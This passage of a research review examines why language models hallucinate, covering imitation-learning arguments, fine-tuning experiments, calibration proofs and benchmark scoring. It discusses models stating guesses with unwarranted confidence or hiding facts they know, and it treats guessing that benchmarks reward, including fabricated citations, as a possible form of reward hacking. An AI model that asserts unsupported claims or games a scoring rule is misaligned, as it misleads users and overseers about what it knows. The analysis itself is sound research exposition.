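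Imitation training can still teach a model to assert what it doesn't know when demonstrators sometimes admit ignorance, because the model learns to predict what they don't know. Suppose they don't know the year for one person in ten, and nothing in the question indicates which person. The model will learn to write "I don't know" 10% of the time, whether or not it knows the year. If the people whose year they don't know are mostly obscure, the model will abstain more often about obscure people, which helps as long as the model and the demonstrators are ignorant of the same things.

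The reverse error occurs when a model has stored facts that its demonstrators don't know. It may have stored the year and still write "I don't know", because the demonstrators would have written that. Gao thought this error less dangerous, although it could lead people to underestimate a model. The same model can make one error in some subjects and the reverse error in others.

The same problem can arise when a model lacks a skill its demonstrators have, rather than a fact they know. In Gao's example, a task includes a calculator that carries a small penalty for each use. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators will use the calculator too rarely, because it copies how often they used it. A similar mismatch may explain GPT-4's claim that 9677 is not prime. People who begin such an answer with "No" have usually done the division already, but the model wrote it before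 doing any.

In principle, developers could fix this by giving the model everything the demonstrators knew. Gao considered that impractical because people leave much of what they know unstated, and because a model gives no sign when it lacks a piece of that knowledge. He expected the problem to persist even in superhuman models, since the objective never rewards a model for matching its confidence to its knowledge. A falling error rate wouldn't refute this forecast, because the forecast is about what a model does when it lacks a fact.

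### When a model treats its own guess as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) describes a related fault that appears after the model guesses. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

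When the model acts alone, it picks a box at random. In every record, however, the opened box held the prize, so the model now predicts a prize with certainty. It has treated its own choice as evidence of inside information. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a), which reveals nothing about where the prize is:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

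Here $a$ is the chosen box and θ is the prize's location. A language model can make the same mistake with words. Once it has guessed "born in 1948", its text resembles that of someone who knew the year, and it may then state the politician's age at her first election without expressing doubt. An ordinary language model treats its own words and the user's words alike as evidence about hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues say that a model should stop counting its own words as evidence while still learning from the user's.

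The report illustrates the effect with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time. Imitators that treated their own choices as evidence of which machine was best settled on a wrong one in two of the three runs shown, while those that treated their choices as interventions ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three. Three runs are too few to establish how often this happens, and the report contains no experiment on a language model.

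Gao uses the same identity as Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind but objects to something different. Ortega and colleagues consider guessing from the prior a sound way to act because it is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a method for trying out options while learning which is best. An agent that pulls a lever sees the result and can correct itself. Gao objects to the guess itself because someone who asks for a birth year gets only the guess.

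Exposure bias should disappear in a model that predicts its demonstrators perfectly, but the bias the DeepMind team describes remains in such a model, however much data it has, as long as the demonstrators act on hidden information. This bias becomes negligible when the context reveals that information, so a summariser given the whole article should show less of it than a chatbot answering from memory.

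### Which calibration does the argument deny?

Behaviour cloning minimises log loss, which has its lowest expected value when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, as they do in the birth-year example. Calling behaviour cloning miscalibrated may therefore seem wrong.

Gao's argument is compatible with this kind of calibration, since his identity holds even if the prior is perfectly calibrated. He argues that the confidence expressed in the model's words doesn't match how often those words are true. "She was born in 1948" expresses near certainty. Biographers who write such sentences are nearly always right, but the model that imitates them is right 34% of the time. Its uncertainty is present in the token probabilities, but a reader who sees one sampled year can't detect it.

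Ortega and colleagues' account also implies that after a model guesses a year, it predicts the next words as if a person had written that year, even though the year was its own guess.

Better calibration over continuations therefore would not eliminate hallucination. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that, for certain classes of facts, even calibrated models must hallucinate at some minimum rate. But the distinction also limits what Gao's argument can show, because if the model's probabilities already reflect its uncertainty, different training might get it to put that uncertainty into words.

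### Schulman's version

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to fine-tuning in a 2023 talk. He described a model's stored facts as a graph and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers from it, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If a training question is about the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to report what it has stored. If the question is about the name of the Han Solo film and the graph lacks "Solo", the model learns to guess, even though the answer in the training data is true.

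The opposite mismatch, where the model knows something the annotator doesn't, trains the model to withhold what it knows. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee and Baghdadi, 2024) gives the example of an annotator who doesn't know who succeeded Joe Biden and writes "I don't know". A model that knows the answer then learns not to state it. Annotators can't easily avoid either mismatch because they don't know what the model knows.

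Goldberg (2023), in an essay restating the talk, added that a model trained on an unfamiliar answer might memorise that question-answer pair, which does little harm but teaches nothing general. If the model instead generalises, as its developers hope, it learns to make things up. In his words, supervised training "teaches the model to lie". He limited the argument to questions the model must answer from memory, and thought supervised training worked well for tasks based on a supplied text.

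This version is narrower than Gao's but easier to test, because researchers can check what a model knows before fine-tuning and choose the training examples accordingly.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this conjecture, for which they cite Gao, Schulman and Goldberg among others, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers for each set. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the resulting models on questions outside those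 sets.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and the damage was large. A model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% accuracy at the early stopping point to 25.8%. On facts that the original model had always answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Over all the training sets, a straight line fitted the results well:

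$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the fractions of the training set that are known and unknown examples the model has learned, and accuracy is a percentage. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question absent from training, although the coefficient was only −3.0. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to answer without grounds.

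But their main test counted known facts that the model could no longer produce, while Schulman's prediction was about guesses at facts the model never had. Their models answered every question unless training included "I don't know", so the main test couldn't detect a greater willingness to guess.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the loss in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models but challenged the explanation for it. With 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts in training, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts.

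To test why learning new facts can lower accuracy on known ones, researchers taught a model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were learning a habit of guessing, both sets should do similar damage, because both contain only unknown facts. With a million facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with at most 4 for the identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the model's internal representations of the invented names became more similar to those of real names.

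This is good evidence that new facts overwrite or obscure similar old ones, and that this interference explains most of what Gekhman and colleagues measured. It is weaker evidence against Schulman's view. A model could learn to guess about strange identifiers without applying that habit to Milan. Kaplan and colleagues also didn't test questions whose answers the model lacked. They reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities during training, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The defect view therefore looks right for forgetting, since a better training procedure prevented most of it without changing the answers in the data.

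### Does the model learn to guess?

An experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, is closer to Schulman's claim. They propose that when a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions, it lowers its loss by learning a single "blind guess", the distribution of responses that fits those questions best on average. The model should then fall back on that guess for any unfamiliar question.

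Researchers trained copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, and the second model's approached half B and half C. Both models still favoured the right letter on familiar questions.

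They then fine-tuned three models on trivia questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second was trained on "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and it increasingly wrote "I don't know" instead. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and its rate of abstaining didn't change with familiarity. So the number of "I don't know" labels matters less than whether they are attached to questions the model can't answer, as Gao's argument implies.

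Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling, on a set in which half of the facts were unknown. At the early stopping point, this reduced the share of questions the model answered from 100% to 58.7% and raised its accuracy on those it answered from 43.0% to 61.8%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, so the model withheld some facts it could have given.

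These experiments used short answers, but *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) studied the long answers that real assistants learn from, using 3,468 conversation openings and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. The researchers split each human answer into claims. Before imitation training, they asked the model five questions about each factual claim and sampled two answers to each question. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew a matching answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. Another model then rewrote each answer to remove unknown claims, or replaced the whole answer with a refusal if too little remained.

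The study's most useful comparison varies only which factual claims stay in the training answers. All three versions of the training data used the same prompts, and each contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The table shows how the resulting models handled 500 biographies and 500 other topics, and what share of their checkable claims was supported.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Biography claims supported | Other topics refused | Other claims supported |
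|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

The models were trained on the same number of refusals, but one declined to write 214 biographies and another declined only 4. This is the best evidence here for Schulman's claim, because it measures willingness to answer. The refusals probably taught a model to abstain when it lacked the facts only if its other training examples didn't teach it to answer anyway. Making half the claims unknown did about as much harm as making all of them unknown. The comparison covers only one base model and one dataset, and the answers with no known facts were also shorter, which could have affected the results.

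The full rewriting method reduced supported claims as well as unsupported ones. On biographies, ordinary fine-tuning produced about 5,100 supported claims and 9,000 unsupported ones, while rewriting produced about 2,600 and 2,000. Training on the rewritten data also led the model to refuse some requests needlessly. On a test of instruction-following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, which hardly depends on remembered facts.

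### Small models trained on larger models' answers

Schulman predicted that training a small model on a larger model's answers, as was done with Alpaca, would make it hallucinate more, because those answers contain facts that the small model lacks. Wee and Baghdadi tested this with two LLaMA models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions, and the researchers replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the smaller model on either its own set of answers or the larger model's.

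Training the model on a larger model's answers instead of its own increased its wrong answers to new questions by an average of 125% over five checkpoints. On a test of roughly 17,500 questions, it gave on average about 790 more wrong answers and 790 more right ones. About 91% of the answers it gave after training on its own answers were right, but only half of the additional answers were. The model had become more willing to guess, as Schulman predicted.

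The cause is less certain, because the larger model's set contained fewer examples of "I don't know". That alone could have made the smaller model answer more often. A control like Kang and colleagues' random labels would have helped separate the two explanations.

Later work on distillation, which trains a small student model on a larger teacher's output, suggests other causes as well. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that standard distillation leaves a student's output less uncertain than its teacher's. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) finds that students inherit their teachers' overconfidence, most often on factual questions, though it examined only students whose distillation had failed. Missing facts should matter less in translation, where the source text supplies the content, but *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation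 for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) still found more hallucination in students than in models of the same size trained on the original data. A student can apparently copy its teacher's faults as well as facts it can't support.

Training a model on its own answers avoids most of the mismatch, but it isn't enough. Becker and colleagues found that training on unfiltered answers from the base model produced slightly less accurate biographies than training on human answers (34.0% of claims supported, compared with 36.0%). Keeping only the claims that Wikipedia supported raised the figure to 42.3%. A model's own answers contain errors, and training on them presumably reinforces those errors.

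### Are unfamiliar examples another data defect?

There is a good case that it does. Training answers unfamiliar to the model resemble the Gigaword headlines that name a day the article doesn't mention, except that the information is missing from the model's weights instead of the source text. Removing or relabelling such answers reduces hallucination without changing the loss function. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 already matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

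But nobody could find this defect by inspecting the dataset. "Solo" is the correct answer to the question about Han Solo, so a fact-checker would approve it. Whether it is a good training example depends on the model, so the data need checking again for each new model. The most familiar facts aren't the best choice either. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 43.6% after training on facts that the model only sometimes got right and 40.5% after training on facts that it always got right.

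Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to write what a knowledgeable person would write. The repair, fine-tuning on filtered or relabelled answers, instead teaches it to write what it can support and to decline otherwise. Engineers can do this with maximum likelihood and a different dataset, but the new dataset encodes a different goal. Gao and Schulman therefore seem to have been right about the cause, at least for fine-tuning, even though much of the remedy is ordinary data work.

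The remedy addresses only part of Gao's argument, because he was also describing models that only imitate their pretraining text. After Becker and colleagues' full rewriting, 44% of the checkable claims in biographies still lacked support. Nobody can filter a pretraining corpus down to what the model already knows, because the model learns most of its facts during pretraining.

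## Would error-free data and ideal training remove hallucination?

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that even a well-calibrated model trained only on true statements will invent some kinds of facts, at a rate that can be estimated from the training text. This limits how much hallucination can be removed in pretraining through better text and better optimisation, the two remedies the defect view has to rely on at that stage. In a 2025 preprint, published in *Nature* in 2026, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to cover prompts and "I don't know" answers, and argued that the way developers score models makes hallucination persist after pretraining.

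### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well must give them some probability. That is useful in a phone keyboard, which can suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a model generates such a sentence by itself, it is almost certainly false, because there are far more possible lunches than real ones.

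In the proof, arbitrary facts are those that a model can't work out from any rule if the training text doesn't state them. Birthdays are an example. Spelling and arithmetic do follow rules, which a model can learn from examples and apply to new cases, so the proof gives no reason to expect errors there.

### Judging an answer and writing one

The 2025 proof compares writing answers with judging them. It divides all the plausible strings a model might produce into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. "I don't know" and every training example count as valid. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in $E$.

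Kalai and colleagues call the judging task Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, half are errors picked uniformly at random, and a classifier has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test strings that this classifier gets wrong, then

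$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, and it is tiny for questions such as a person's birthday. With prompts, it becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the strings it accepts and their total probability under the training distribution.

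Suppose a model has never seen someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. If we ignore abstention, there are 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364. No date reaches it, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test strings. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then $2 \times \tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{364}$, or about 99.7%, which is very close to the model's real error rate of 364/365.

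The general proof treats accepted and rejected strings separately. Each error that the classifier accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model must have given it a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice that share. Among rejected strings, the classifier's mistakes are the valid ones. If these make up 30% of the training distribution, they add 15 percentage points of classification error, because training examples are only half of the test. A calibrated model also gives about 30% of its probability to rejected strings. Very little of this can go to valid strings, since there are few of them and each gets at most $1/|E|$. Nearly all of the 30% therefore goes to errors, which is about twice the 15 points of classification error.

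Much of this argument depends on calibration, which maximum-likelihood training encourages. Suppose the accepted strings make up 80% of the training distribution but get only 70% of the model's probability. Scaling up their probabilities would lower the loss at a rate of exactly δ. Training should therefore bring δ close to zero in any model flexible enough to make that adjustment. This is a weak form of calibration, since the model in the birthday example meets it perfectly with no information about the correct dates.

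The argument does not depend on transformers or next-token prediction. Kalai and Vempala point out that any probability distribution over documents can be written as a series of next-token probabilities, so writing one token at a time is not in itself a statistical cause of error. Exposure bias and snowballing may add errors, but eliminating them would not lower this minimum.

### How many birthdays a model should get wrong

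Applying the bound requires an estimate of how often a model will be asked about a fact that its training text never stated. Alan Turing's method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates this from the items that appear exactly once. If one person's birthday makes up a fraction $q$ of all birthday statements, it contributes on average $q(1-q)^{N-1}$ to the share of $N$ training examples that appear only once. The chance that it is missing from training and comes up next is $q(1-q)^N$. These two quantities are nearly equal, so the share of examples that appear once, called the singleton rate (sr), estimates the share of future questions about unseen facts.

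For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to prompt $c$. They give the example of a corpus in which 20% of birthday facts appear once, and conclude that a base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining, should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

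With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives a slightly lower minimum of 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. With a million examples the minimum is below 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no minimum above zero, so the subtracted terms matter only for small corpora. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, with 100 million examples, some calibrated learner can keep its error rate to about 20.1%. About 20% is therefore the right figure for an ideal learner, and real models can do worse.

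The 20% singleton rate is an estimate of the share of new questions that will be about people missing from the corpus. Suppose a corpus contains 100 birthday statements, of which 20 concern people mentioned once and 80 concern eight people mentioned ten times each. The singleton rate is 20% because it counts statements, although 20 of the 28 people are mentioned only once. An ideal learner memorises all 28 birthdays, so its errors come from new questions about people who are not in the corpus. About a fifth of new questions should be of this kind, provided they follow the same distribution as the corpus. Real users may ask about obscure people more or less often than the training text mentions them.

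More training text would help only if it repeated rare facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows, and that developers remove duplicates from training text.

### Models that never make an error

A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, which is consistent with the theorem because such a model is badly calibrated. If the training text always states a date, the model gives all its probability to a reply that the text never contains, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. A model that only recites training documents also avoids errors, but it gives no probability to true statements it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful exception, a program that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else.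 They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models that fit their training text well but not exactly. A model that matched the text exactly would make no errors if the text had none, but it would need an impractically large amount of data.

The proof in effect formalizes Gao's argument about imitation. When asked for a birthday that does not appear in the training data, the ideal learner abstains at exactly the rate found in the training text for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random.

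The bound also assumes that the model samples from its own distribution. If the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1% and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, each date gets about 0.27%. A system that always returned its most likely complete answer would then say "I don't know", even though the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Greedy decoding would still give a date if the answer starts with a month, because each month has a probability of about 8% and the model would choose one before reaching the day.

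### Errors that the minimum does not explain

The birthday argument doesn't cover several familiar kinds of hallucination. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent references. Chatbots have still invented them, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one reason. They also see no clear statistical reason for hallucination in tasks with a source, since a system that can check its output against the source could discard whatever the source doesn't support. Most of the errors in Ji and colleagues' survey occur in such tasks, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

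The minimum is also weak for questions with few possible answers. If a question has five wrong answers, the term $2/|E_c|$ is 0.4, which cancels a singleton rate of 20%. Kalai and colleagues have a separate result for multiple-choice questions, but it depends on how well the best model of a given type can classify answers, not on how often facts appear.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes some errors to poor models. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, cannot tell whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind" when the pronoun that decides it is at the start of the sentence. If the two are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar problem when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly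 counted one. Better models remove errors of this kind, as the defect view predicts.

### Why a guess scores better than an honest blank

The theorem covers only pretraining, and a developer could train a model to abstain afterwards. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while an abstention has none. Abstaining therefore never maximizes the expected score, however uncertain the answer, and a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain.

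Their remedy is to charge for mistakes. Suppose a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct one earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. A model that is right with probability $q$ can expect

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $q(1-t) - (1-q)t = q - t$, so answering pays only if $q$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.5$ a mistake costs 1 point, at $t = 0.75$ it costs 3 and at $t = 0.9$ it costs 9. (The preprint gives 2 for $t = 0.75$, which is a slip.) A model that thinks a birth year has a 40% chance of being right should state it if $t$ is 0.25 and abstain if $t$ is 0.5.

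Some national exams have long penalised wrong answers, as have earlier hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes. First, each question should state the confidence threshold for answering, because otherwise a model that abstains often and one that guesses often make different trade-offs, and neither is best. Second, the main benchmarks should include the penalty, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if dozens of others reward guessing. Stated thresholds would also let testers check whether a model abstains more as the threshold rises, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

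### The evidence about benchmarks

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine of them, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, while one that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, so "I don't know" could easily score lower than a reply containing hallucinations.

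Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. But calibration error doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates, because a model that got every answer wrong and gave each one 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) criticizes binary grading in much the same way and lists most of the same benchmarks. It adds little independent support, since it relies on analyses from 2023, which predate MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam.

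In OpenAI's post about the preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show the results of applying the proposed penalty to the published percentages.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, $t = 0.25$ | 13 | −1 |
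| Points per 100 questions, $t = 0.5$ | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher. It would keep its lead only if the penalty for a mistake were less than about 0.04 points, which would suit someone willing to accept an answer with only a 4% chance of being right. At $t = 0.5$, both models score lower than a model that never answers, though the recalculated scores may understate what they could do because neither was told about a penalty.

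The comparison shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. It is weaker evidence that accuracy scores cause hallucination, because the two models differ in many ways besides how often they guess. If anything, it shows that developers can resist the pressure from leaderboards, since OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of these questions while the leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining.

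The survey shows how benchmarks score answers, but it too leaves open how far those scores shape the rewards that developers use in training. Even according to the post, evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. When introducing the work of Kalai and colleagues in a talk, Santosh Vempala called it "entirely theoretical".

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a related objection, which it presents as a complement to the theory, not a correction. A model may answer wrongly because it can't retrieve the fact or because it has learned that abstaining isn't rewarded. Kalai and colleagues name both causes, but an analysis of the training objective cannot separate them. The 2026 study therefore compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but an honest reply to one looks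 different from an honest reply to the other.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu and colleagues (2024) used a different argument to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. As restated in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025), their result implies that for some possible set of truths, every language model gives wrong answers to infinitely many questions.

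A simple version of the diagonal argument starts by listing all language models, which is possible in principle because each one is a computer program, and all possible questions. We can then define the truth so that the answers the first $i$ models give to question $i$ are all wrong and some other answer is right. The tenth model is then wrong about question 10 and every later question, and every other model is likewise wrong from the question with its own number onwards. Using more data or a new architecture only produces a different model on the same list, so it doesn't prevent these errors.

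The proof's list of models includes one that always says "I don't know", so the construction has to count that answer as wrong for infinitely many questions. Kalai and colleagues never count it as an error. This difference explains how one group can prove that hallucination is inevitable while the other denies it. The proof shows that no program can answer every question correctly, not that every program must assert falsehoods.

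Suzuki and colleagues also object that an infinite set of questions can be extremely unlikely to come up. If question $i$ has a probability of $(1/2)^i$, a model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but meets one of them only about once in a million questions. They prove that, whatever the correct answers are and however often each question occurs, enough correct training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the diagonal argument cannot explain it, so the cause must be the data or the algorithm.

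The proof by Suzuki and colleagues gives the defect view less support than it seems to, because its learner memorises question-answer pairs and returns a blank for anything it hasn't stored. The data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data can be huge, and offer the result as a rebuttal of the diagonal argument, not as a practical training method.

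They set Kalai and Vempala's result aside because they read it as being about training data whose distribution differs from that of the real world, but Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents come from the same distribution the model is trying to learn. The two results differ in how much data they allow. With enough data, hardly any question would be new, the singleton rate would be close to zero and the minimum error rate would vanish. Real corpora contain far too little data on arbitrary facts for this to happen.

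### A wrong objective or a wrong incentive?

For arbitrary facts, the theorem is evidence against the defect view. A model trained on text with no false statements, with no faulty encoder and no optimisation failure, would still invent birthdays, because fitting the training text requires assigning some probability to invented ones. Retrieval can supply some of the missing facts, so in that sense the problem is missing data. But search will sometimes fail too, and the model must then either guess or abstain.

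The scoring argument is harder to assign to one side. Scoring rules resemble a repairable defect because they are easy to change, but they also determine what developers reward, and Kalai and colleagues call the existing evaluations "not aligned". If they are right, the technical repair is simple, and the difficulty is getting rival developers and leaderboards to adopt it.

The ideal learner in the proof would probably count as misaligned under the Codex test when it invents a birthday. It gives a stored birthday far more probability than any single date for a person who isn't in its training data, and a developer could use that difference to make it abstain. The proof doesn't establish that the difference is equally clear in a real network trained on real text.

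## Does a model know when it does not know?

Kalai and colleagues' proof leaves open whether real networks represent the difference between stored and missing facts. If they do, a model that invents a birthday comes close to being misaligned in the strict sense. Otherwise, the invented date is an honest error that the model could have avoided only by also refusing questions it could have answered.

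### Token probabilities, stated confidence and internal signals

Token probabilities are the easiest place to look for a sign that a model lacks a fact. But Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that these probabilities can also be low because an answer can be worded in several ways. For example, a model splits probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", even though they are the same answer.

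Semantic entropy reduces this problem by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, compute it as

$$SE \approx -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \log p(c_i \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $C$ is the number of groups and $p(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability of group $i$. If all the answers mean the same thing, the result is zero. For the three birth years with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is about 1.11.

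A model's stated confidence, which is what it writes when asked how sure it is, can conflict with its other signals. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various players, films, songs and cities. The model leaned towards "Yes" even when it had got every tested fact about them wrong.

Internal signals are patterns in a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. Only someone with access to the network can read them, usually with a probe. They may contain information that never affects the text, so a researcher who finds a signal must also show that the model uses it, or could learn to.

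### Models that grade their own answers

Kadavath and colleagues studied pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They sampled an answer from a model, put it back into the prompt as a "proposed answer" and asked the same model whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True".

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it became fairly well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size. Judgements of short answers also improved when the prompt listed five of the model's own samples, presumably because disagreement among them, such as three different birthdays for Kalai, was a sign that an answer might be wrong.

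The models were much worse at choosing an explicit "none of the above" option. When it replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions, accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose it too rarely.

P(True) requires an answer to judge. The researchers also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model with an extra output that predicted the label.

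The results below are AUROC values for the 52-billion-parameter model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one it can't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
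| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well but did little better than chance on story completion, where it gave low scores to almost everything. Larger models transferred better to new tasks but were often poorly calibrated on them.

### Is the score about the model or the question?

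A high AUROC doesn't prove that a model has information about itself. Questions about obscure people are hard for every model, so P(IK) could be a measure of general difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same design but different pretraining text. They looked at trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions that only A got right and 40.8% on those that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 40.9% and 47.7%. Both differences are in the direction we would expect if the models had self-knowledge, but they are small.

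In a second test, the researchers trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted A's successes as well as A itself did (both had an AUROC of 0.863). For B's successes, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. Most of the predictive power therefore seems to come from features of the question that any similar model could pick up.

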